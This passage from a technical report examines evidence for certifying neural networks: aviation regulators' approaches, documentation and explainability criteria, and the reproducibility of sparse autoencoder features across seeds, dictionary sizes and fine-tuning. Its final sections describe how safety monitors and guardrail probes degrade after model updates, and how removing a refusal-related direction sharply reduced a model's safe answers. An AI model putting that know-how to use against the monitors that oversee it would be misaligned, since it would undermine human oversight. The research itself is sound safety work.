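EASA gives a network's internals some role in assurance. Its concept paper of March 2024 distinguishes operational explainability, which helps pilots and controllers understand an output in time to act on it, from development explainability, which helps engineers and auditors trace and justify the model's behaviour. It treats operational explainability as a matter of human factors and development explainability as part of assurance. Development explainability can include heatmaps or rules over neurons like those that Prophecy extracts, so a developer could probably offer feature records as evidence too. But EASA recognises that full insight into a network's internal logic may be unachievable and expects additional safety measures in that case, so it does not rule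 out a network whose features nobody can describe.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it has met with industry and described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements and show that the deployed system meets them.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
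| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data |
| Behaviour | Outputs for inputs inside the operating domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error in use |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

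Engineers can measure all six from data and outputs alone. The definition of behaviour separates intended from unintended by where the input lies. Oddly, this means the network that uses the pavement to detect pedestrians would count as behaving as intended on any street within its domain, and its fault would show up only as an error rate, if at all.

Both agencies have endorsed the concerns behind a joint standard, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE International as ARP6983. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure this unit as a whole, so the parts inside a network don't need their own documents. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), state the underlying view that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

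The first issue of the standard will apply only to Levels C and D, and only to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. It received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot in 2025 and was aiming at the time to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, the page for the responsible working group, EUROCAE's WG-114, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

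The FAA has reservations about the draft because the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished network. The disagreement is over whether good process or good test results should count for more, and neither approach would require anyone to record what the network represents.

### A network the FAA accepted

Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the three people who wrote *Finding Common Ground*, has taken a network through the FAA's process. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network instead of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose a Level D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on what kind of evidence a network needs.

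The company submitted a paper that described the network's architecture and operating domain, its training data and training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved a document on how such evidence could satisfy its airworthiness requirements. None of the items Bezzecchi and colleagues list concerns what the network represents internally. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes a speaker on the project who took the same view, that engineers should judge a function of the product, such as the altitude advice, by what it does and how it affects safety, whether a neural network or conventional software performs it.

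The case shows that a regulator can accept a network without feature records, but it was an easy case because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice and the conventional algorithm can presumably calculate the right answer for any combination of inputs. Engineers could therefore compare the network with the algorithm on as many inputs as they had time to test. They couldn't check a network that detects pedestrians in photographs this way, because no algorithm can calculate the right answer for any photograph it is given.

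### Documentation outside aviation

Most developers who publish a model describe it in a model card, a short document that covers matters such as intended use. The format dates from 2019 and spread through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten cards with three documentation frameworks and 26 guidelines on ethics and AI. Half the cards were examples that earlier studies had praised, and half were for models that were popular at the time.

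All ten cards covered the quality of the data, the training process or the results, and seven gave details of the architecture. None covered explainability, although nearly all the guidelines call for developers to state how a model's outputs are explained and for whom. The sample is small, but the result is not surprising because, by the study's own coding, the model card framework does not call for this information. Two other frameworks, which cover whole AI systems, do.

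If developers do provide explanations, someone has to check them. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a card for reporting the quality of an explanation method. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration and had medical devices in mind. The card describes the method, its users and its known failures, and then reports on four criteria:

- **Consistency:** whether similar inputs get similar explanations.
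- **Plausibility:** whether the explanation agrees with what an expert would point to.
- **Fidelity:** whether it reflects how the model actually reached its output.
- **Usefulness:** whether it helps people do their task better or faster.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three on two kinds of heatmap for a network that detects breast lesions. They used synthetic mammograms, so they knew where each lesion was. The heatmaps changed noticeably when they lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. They tested fidelity partly by scrambling the network's weights. If a heatmap looks the same afterwards, it can't depend on anything the network learned.

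An explanation can have high fidelity but low plausibility. If a network distinguishes sick from healthy patients by the background of the image, a faithful explanation will highlight the background and look wrong to a radiologist. A reviewer needs that explanation more than a plausible but unfaithful one. The same criteria could apply to feature records, but the card has no pass marks, which Lago and colleagues leave to each application.

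Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation required for high-risk systems, including the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices, the relevance of the different parameters, the training data and the test results. The bank could plausibly meet the item on parameters for its loan model by explaining which inputs matter most, since the annex does not mention learned features. In aviation, the Act works mainly through existing safety law. EASA (2026) reports that in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications in response to the Act's requirements. It describes assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain.

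### What behavioural evidence leaves out

Test results support claims only about conditions like those tested. Suppose engineers test an obstacle detector on 3,000 images drawn at random from its operating domain and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than 1 in 1,000. But if only 1 per cent of the images show fog, they have just 30 foggy images, and at the same confidence level the error rate in fog could be as high as 9.5 per cent. Engineers can collect more foggy images if they think of fog, but they cannot do this for a condition that nobody has listed.

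In ordinary software, traceability and coverage can reveal an unwanted function without anyone having to guess what would trigger it. For a neural network, records of data and performance replace the link from a requirement to the code, because they show how far the network meets the requirement. They are a much weaker substitute for the link from the code back to a requirement. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that developers need additional ways to detect unintended functions, because a coverage score no longer helps. The committee behind ED-324 aims to limit unintended behaviour at the level of the whole system. This may contain the harm, but it does not reveal the cause.

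The statement of concerns that led to the draft standard includes unintended behaviour and poor explainability, and EASA's concept paper lists them among the main challenges. Because of these concerns, regulators have so far accepted behavioural evidence only for functions whose failure would do limited harm.

Feature records would not necessarily satisfy them for the rest. The melanoma case supports both sides. Only a behavioural test showed that the first repair had failed, but the researchers had found neurons for red skin before they tinted any photographs.

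The four views differ on five questions that evidence can help to settle. The first is repeatability, since a catalogue can hardly serve as a parts list if a second analysis of the same network produces different parts. The second is validity after change, which matters to anyone who updates a model, because records that become invalid with every update may not be worth keeping. The third is the accuracy of descriptions, which affects even a team that documents a single feature, whether it chose the name before training or afterwards. The fourth is coverage, which matters most for requirements that something must never happen, because a short list of features cannot support them. The last is usefulness, meaning whether reviewers who have feature records find faults that they would miss with data and test results alone.

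## Do repeated analyses find the same features?

Two engineers who take the same machine apart should list the same parts. Researchers can test feature catalogues in a similar way by training two SAEs on the same activation vectors from the same network, changing only the random seed. Any disagreement between the two dictionaries then comes from the method, because the network has not changed.

### Comparing two dictionaries

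An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so latent 1,207 in one run is usually unrelated to latent 1,207 in another. Researchers therefore look for latents with similar directions across runs. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

To compare two dictionaries, researchers use an algorithm that pairs their latents one to one and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They then count a pair as shared if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.7. The pairing is one to one because matching each latent to its nearest counterpart might pair several latents in one dictionary with the same latent in the other.

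In a layer with two neurons, an angle is enough to describe a direction. Suppose one SAE learns directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and another learns directions at 5, 45 and 170 degrees. The best matching is:

| Direction in one SAE | Counterpart in the other | Angle between them | Cosine | Shared at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5° | 5° | 0.996 | Yes |
| 60° | 45° | 15° | 0.966 | Yes |
| 120° | 170° | 50° | 0.643 | No |

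Two of the three features count as shared. With a threshold of 0.6, all three would count, and with 0.97, only one would, so a percentage of shared features means little unless the threshold is also given.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In a plane, this is a lenient requirement, because a random direction has a one in four chance of being that close to a given one. It is a much stricter requirement in a real network, whose activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, calculate that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average cosine of about 0.035, ignoring the sign.

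### How much depends on the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied a strict version of this test. They matched the encoder vectors, which determine when latents are active, separately from the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

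Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, yet they shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. About 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the curve that best fitted this share as SAEs were added levelled off above zero.

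Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1 and a completely different label. A reviewer with only the other catalogue would not have known that this feature existed.

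The settings also affect the overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in SAEs with more latents active at once, and more overlap after longer training. They also found that TopK SAEs agreed less between seeds than SAEs like those in the earlier worked example, which use a penalty to limit how many latents are active. A TopK SAE instead keeps the *k* highest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Earlier studies had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared, but those studies used the penalty and smaller dictionaries. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that often less than half are shared and recommends that researchers report the overlap alongside reconstruction loss.

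Catalogues seldom make this easy to check. The Neuronpedia entry for latent 4,397 doesn't list a seed. The latent comes from an SAE in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Another group had found matching features in adjacent layers of that collection. Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depend on the shared seed, so they may exaggerate how well independent analyses would agree.

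### Which features come back

A reviewer cannot tell from a single percentage which records to trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead estimated how likely each feature is to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

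About 52 per cent of the features were stable and 10 per cent unstable, and on average a feature reappeared in roughly three-quarters of the runs. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 42 per cent, because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only the decoder directions.

The researchers tested how much the unstable features matter by removing features from the reconstruction and measuring the damage. Unstable features are active on about 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more.

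The labels also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of labels for unstable features and 32 per cent of those for stable ones. Unstable features are therefore more likely than stable ones to respond to fragments of words, and less likely to respond to something a reviewer might care about.

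This is reassuring for a reviewer who wants to understand how the network normally behaves, but less so for one who must verify that something never happens, because the damage is again an average over ordinary text, and rare features are the most likely to be missing from a second dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the individual directions of unstable features seldom reappear, but together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. To see whether an SAE could describe the same region with different directions each time, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane within a 32-dimensional space. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the 20 in the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. The researchers note that this does not prove that every unstable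 feature in a real network arises in the same way.

The type of SAE affects stability, and the more stable types are usually somewhat less accurate. The table shows results for the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs, which Gemma Scope uses, have learned thresholds. A HierarchicalTopK SAE is trained to work with several values of *k* at once.

| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
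|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The SAE with the best reconstruction has the least stable features. A team that chose an SAE only for its low reconstruction error would therefore get the catalogue of features that another team is least likely to reproduce.

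Finally, the researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its features were stable, so the stability of the trained model's features must come largely from what GPT-2 learned. However, an automatic test of the labels could give high scores to the random network's features, so a plausible label is no evidence that a second analysis would find the same feature.

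### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from stopping training too early. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. The similarity levelled off at an average cosine of 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Random dictionaries score about 0.3, far above zero, because a direction's best match among many random candidates is always fairly close.

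Liu found similar behaviour in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is within 1.5 per cent of the random value. A team that monitored only reconstruction loss could publish a catalogue at this stage without noticing the low similarity.

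More data also helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The results below are for Google's Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies its limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of each token.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: encoder and decoder give the same counterpart | BatchTopK: shared at 0.7 | SAE with penalty: shared at 0.7 |
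|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and nearly as good with 25 million, but the features took much longer to stabilize. Weak matches can also pair unrelated features. In one pair with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent was labelled as words about medicine, particularly cancer, and the other as mathematical expressions and code.

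These figures don't measure agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely among many thousands of latents unless both SAEs had started from the same random values. Two independent teams might therefore agree less than the figures in the table.

Longer training reduces the instability but does not remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent when they trained on 10 billion tokens.

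### Attempts to make the dictionaries agree

Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with an added penalty on large weights. They tested this on Pythia-70M, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and three seeds. The share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict test rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

However, that percentage counts only live latents, and the penalty left about 90 per cent of latents dead. In one setting, 1,699 stayed live. If 35 per cent of those are shared, there are about 600 shared features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. So the number of reproducible features roughly doubled, but most of the rise in the percentage came from removing features that were not reproducible. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same features, but they have not tested this.

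The surviving features were also better for steering the model's output. When the researchers added a feature's direction to the model's activations, a language model rated the resulting text as closer to the feature's label in 13.0 per cent of cases, up from 6.3 per cent. But only 185 of the 300 sampled features had a valid label, so the comparison leaves out those that were hardest to explain.

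*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) makes three changes to a TopK SAE with 4,096 latents. It allows latents to have negative activations, so the dictionary no longer needs separate latents for opposite directions. It adds a penalty that keeps the directions of latents that are active together nearly perpendicular. It also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its estimate five times. The table shows how well runs with different seeds agreed after each change.

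| Design | Artificial data: average cosine | Pythia-160M: average cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap in which latents are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.606 | 0.813 | 39.8% |
| With negative activations | 0.935 | 0.873 | 63.1% |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.858 | 52.6% |
| With the revised encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.797 | 37.5% |

The full design was almost perfect on artificial data but slightly worse than an ordinary SAE on a real language model. Nelson and colleagues attribute the weaker result to difficulties in training. The simplest change did best on Pythia, while the version with the penalty had the highest overlap on a vision model. Methods that researchers have tested only on artificial data may therefore do less well on real models.

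The last column matters for feature records because two SAEs can have similar dictionaries but activate different latents on the same text. Two teams using these SAEs could then record the same direction but give different activation conditions for it.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the encoder. Their method searches for the best activations for each input separately, then adjusts the dictionary and repeats. It also corrects activations that the sparsity penalty makes too small, and discourages near-duplicate directions. They tested it in 36 configurations on two vision models and two small language models, with dictionaries of about 3,000 to 12,000 latents and three seeds.

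The matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84, and the activations of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 per cent higher than the average for six kinds of SAE, but 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than the best competitor on each measure. In the largest dictionaries for one vision model, about 9,000 directions were consistent across seeds, compared with 4,000 for an SAE with a penalty. Training requires more computation because of the search, and Choi and colleagues have not tried the method on models with billions of parameters.

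Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often in many SAEs. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activation vectors almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This is attractive for documentation because every entry would come with evidence that other runs had found it. Whoever makes the catalogue would have to train several SAEs, although the researchers found that a modest number was enough.

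### What the theory guarantees

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data leave only one possible answer. Nelson and colleagues define an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same activations, apart from the order and signs of the latents. If two runs disagree, they can't both have found a single true list of features, though agreement wouldn't prove that the features are the network's own.

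Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) proves that in a simple case, where all activation vectors lie along one line, infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly, and the directions in these SAEs can be almost completely different.

Suppose the signal is a vector of length 1. One SAE could use a single latent that points the same way. Another could use two latents, each 80 degrees away from the signal on opposite sides. If both have an activation of 2.88, their sideways parts cancel and they add up to the signal. A third SAE could do the same with two latents that lean 80 degrees away at right angles to the first pair. Each latent in the second SAE would then have a cosine of only 0.03 with each latent in the third, so those two SAEs would have no features in common.

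If *k* is at least 2, training a TopK SAE does not favor the single latent over a leaning pair. The sparsity penalty in the earlier worked example does, because the activations in a leaning pair add up to 5.76 instead of 1. This may partly explain why SAEs with a penalty agree better between seeds.

Two analyses that use the same dictionary can still disagree about which features are active. In the toy layer, citations, dialogue and Korean text at strengths of 10, 5 and 6 rebuilt the vector (3, 4) just as well as citations alone. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

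They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and activations if all of the following hold:

- Both reconstruct almost every input closely.
- The latents active on any two typical inputs have directions close to right angles.
- Latents appear in varied combinations, so that no two always occur together.
- The strengths of active latents vary enough.

The guarantee becomes exact only as the reconstruction error approaches zero. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 per cent of the variance unexplained, so we could infer little about them from a guarantee of this kind.

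Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data learns the same features as one trained on all of it, provided that both have the same training objective, the data are representative, training finds the best solution, and all the best solutions use the same features. But whether all the best solutions use the same features is the question at issue. According to Choi and colleagues, classical guarantees for learning a dictionary from data also require a starting point close to the true dictionary, and for a real network nobody knows where that is.

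Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, ask when a particular claim about a feature is safe. They count a true feature as recovered if some direction in the dictionary has a high enough cosine with it. Their certificates give the amount a dictionary can change before such a claim might fail. For example, if a direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the feature (an angle of about 26 degrees) and the threshold is 0.7 (about 46 degrees), the feature must still count as recovered as long as no direction turns by more than 19 degrees.

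They proved the certificates and then tested them on toy models and artificial dictionaries, where none was wrong. But the certificates could not usefully certify any feature across dictionaries from different seeds, or even between two stages of the same training run, because the directions had moved too far. 55 per cent of the features were recovered with some of the three seeds but not others, while the average cosine between true features and their nearest directions varied by at most 0.0054. A catalogue's overall score can therefore stay steady even when more than half of its entries change.

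### What changes with the size of the dictionary

Even if a method found the same features with every seed, the researcher would still have to choose the dictionary size. Larger dictionaries often divide a feature into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In one example from Bricken and colleagues, a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

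Feature splitting need not cause trouble. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a small l. A reviewer could use both records together if someone had noted the connection.

Feature absorption is harder to detect. In another SAE for the same model, latent 6,510 appears to detect words that begin with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where latent 1,085, which responds to that word, is active instead. When the researchers removed the part of latent 1,085 that pointed in the "begins with S" direction, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Latent 1,085 had therefore been carrying the information about S in place of latent 6,510.

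The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word "sand" then gives the vector (1, 0), and "short" gives (1, 1). An SAE could represent "short" in two ways:

| | Latents active on "short" | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "Begins with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | A combined latent, pointing halfway between them, at 1.41 | 1.41 |

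Both are exact, but absorption has the lower penalty, so training favours it. The latent for S must then output 0 for "short". Its encoder can do this with the vector (1, −1), which gives 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in an artificial example with four known features, and they prove that it lowers the loss whenever one feature appears only together with another. They found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve it.

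A bank that relied on a latent for "foreign national" could have the same problem. If common nationalities had their own latents, the general latent might not activate for the foreign applicants the bank sees most often. The record's label would look right on every example where the latent was active, so the bank would find the gap only by testing applicants for whom it should be active.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size would give a definitive list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They studied eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

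One test of completeness is to insert latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent repeats information the smaller SAE already has, that information is counted twice and the reconstruction gets worse. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added something new. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. Adding such latents usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information entirely. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure".

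Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training another SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary instead of on activation vectors. The new SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

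The arithmetic is the same as for absorption. A blue square needs two active latents if the dictionary has separate latents for three colours and three shapes, but only one if it has a latent for each of the nine combinations. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to have latents for the combinations.

The decomposition explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so combinations of simpler parts account for only some of the large dictionary. The study also did not include dictionaries with millions of latents, but its results suggest that small dictionaries leave out some features and large ones combine features that could be separate. Leask and colleagues doubt that simply training larger SAEs will produce a canonical set of features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

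Features can agree well between seeds and still depend on the size of the dictionary. In a study of a vision model by Choi and colleagues, the most repeatable method found one direction for golden retrievers. With a larger dictionary, it found six, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. The retriever latent hardly changed in two kinds of SAE that agreed less well between seeds.

### An artefact or one map among several

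One interpretation is that the list of features is an artefact of the method. Changing the seed, the dictionary size or the type of SAE changes the features, and nothing in the mathematics singles out one version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the possibility that an SAE finds only one of many mediocre decompositions.

Another interpretation is that each dictionary is one useful description among several, as with map projections. Mercator and equal-area maps both describe the Earth, but a Mercator map preserves angles and exaggerates the size of Greenland, while an equal-area map preserves relative sizes and distorts shapes. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view when they call an SAE's features a pragmatically useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

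The map comparison fits the stable features well. They reappear in nearly every run, carry most of what the network needs for its predictions, and largely disappear when the network has random weights. A pure artefact of the SAE would not depend so strongly on what the network had learned. The comparison is weaker for unstable features, because cartographers have exact formulas for converting between projections and nobody has one for converting between dictionaries. At best, the unstable features occupy a real region in largely accidental directions.

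The fact that two dictionaries both reconstruct the data is also not enough to call them equally valid. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied small networks that solve equations from physics. They compared latents with physical quantities calculated without the network, such as the steepness of the solution. The strongest correlation was 0.951, ignoring the sign. Removing a well-matched latent also had an effect 1.2 to 4.2 times more concentrated in space and time than removing a component found by two standard statistical methods. If two dictionaries both passed tests like these, there would be stronger evidence that they are equally valid.

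The choice between these interpretations affects what a record's identifier can refer to. If the list is an artefact, "latent 1,207" identifies only an entry in the SAE's file, not anything in the network. An engineer could use it to find the entry again, but should not link a requirement to it, because another analysis might not produce a matching entry.

If the dictionary is more like a map, the identifier is like a grid reference, which is meaningful only with the name of the map. Somebody also has to keep the SAE's file, because a team using a different seed could not recreate it. Cammarata's proposal to list neurons instead avoids this problem, because the network fixes their positions.

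A feature record is more useful if people can find the same feature in other dictionaries. The record could therefore list the closest latents in those dictionaries, with their cosine similarities, and state how often the feature reappeared. An entry might read "latent 1,207, found in 91 of 95 other runs at a cosine of 0.7, divided into three latents in the larger dictionary". If a feature reappeared in only 3 of 95 runs, it would be more useful to record the region of activation space it belongs to, since a second team could probably find that region.

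## Does a record stay valid when the model changes?

When engineers change a component under version control, they reopen its record and check the parts that exchange data with it. They can leave the other records alone because they know what they changed. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on new examples, usually changes weights throughout the network, so engineers following the same rule would have to reopen every record. A large dictionary of features could have millions of records, so a practical review needs a way to find the few that are no longer accurate.

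A model update can make one field of a record wrong while leaving another correct. A latent's direction may still help to rebuild the activation vectors even though the latent is now active on different text. Or the latent may be active on the same text but have a different effect on the output.

### Reusing a dictionary after fine-tuning

Developers usually train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it into a chat model that follows instructions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether an SAE trained on the base model still works on the chat model. They replaced the chat model's activation vectors at a middle layer with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. On Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base model's SAE did nearly as well as one trained on the chat model.

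Using the base model's SAE on the chat model failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. It also failed on unusually large activation vectors, many of them at the marker that opens a text. These make up less than 1 per cent of the total, but the errors spread, so the researchers left these vectors out of most tests. Training the Mistral SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed this problem, compared with 800 million for training a new SAE. The researchers did not check how interpretable the repaired latents were, so someone would still have to test the old labels. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports better results for the next Gemma generation, where using the base model's SAE raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model.

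These tests measure how well the whole dictionary fits, which is a weak test of a single record. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) examined both the whole dictionary and single records. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. The unexplained variance rose by about 5 per cent when the text changed from pre-training data to chats, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when the model changed too. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text.

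The individual latents were much less stable. Galichin and colleagues fed the same text to both versions of each model and selected the tokens where the two activation vectors differed most, roughly 13 to 17 per cent of the total. For these tokens, the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE allows 100 active latents per token, so between about 18 and 67 of the 100 were the same. This limit probably somewhat understates the overlap, because a latent that slips from 100th to 101st place counts as inactive.

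The researchers listed the 64 latents most specific to harmful requests in both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Only 5 latents were on both lists. When they used the chat model's list to build a direction and removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100 to about 10 per cent. With the base model's list, it fell only to about 70 per cent. Part of the mismatch may arise because base models have no chat format, so the researchers had to read their activations at a different token. Even so, a reviewer who relied on the base model's records would have missed most of the latents behind the chat model's refusals.

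Concept vectors have a similar problem. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested concept vectors used to monitor a model for things like private data. They worked less well after fine-tuning, but fitting new ones recovered most of the lost performance. The network still represented the concepts, but in slightly different directions. Fine-tuning aimed at privacy did the most damage to the privacy monitors, while safety fine-tuning left the refusal monitor fairly stable, so an update's purpose is only a rough guide to which records it affects.

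A monitor's threshold can fail after an update even if the direction still works. Suppose a monitor in the earlier two-neuron layer flags any text whose citations score is above 3, and an update adds 1 to both neurons' activations on every input. Each score rises by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The direction and the ranking of the texts are unchanged, but a harmless text that used to score 2 now scores 3.4 and sets off the monitor.

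*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied monitors from four base models to their successors, including distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. The monitors still separated harmful from harmless prompts well enough to be reused. But *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that, at their original threshold, they flagged more harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. The angle between the old and new directions was also a poor guide to whether a monitor still worked. A change review therefore has to include rerunning the monitor on examples, not just comparing the old and new directions.

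### What reasoning training changes

Developers often teach models to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. In small models, this has changed features only modestly, though it might be expected to change them more than chat training does. *SAEPO* (2026) used one unchanged SAE while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and code, then ran the same solutions through the versions of the model from before and after training.

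| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between activation vector and reconstruction, before | 0.957 | 0.952 |
| The same, after | 0.932 to 0.940 | 0.945 to 0.949 |
| Share of the 1,000 most often active latents still in the top 1,000 | 94.3% to 94.8% | 96.6% to 97.1% |

The drop in the cosine from 0.957 to 0.932 is larger than it looks, because the share of a vector's squared length that lies outside the direction of its reconstruction rises from about 8 per cent to about 13 per cent. The last row is reassuring, but it measures only how often latents are active, and a latent could be active just as often on different inputs.

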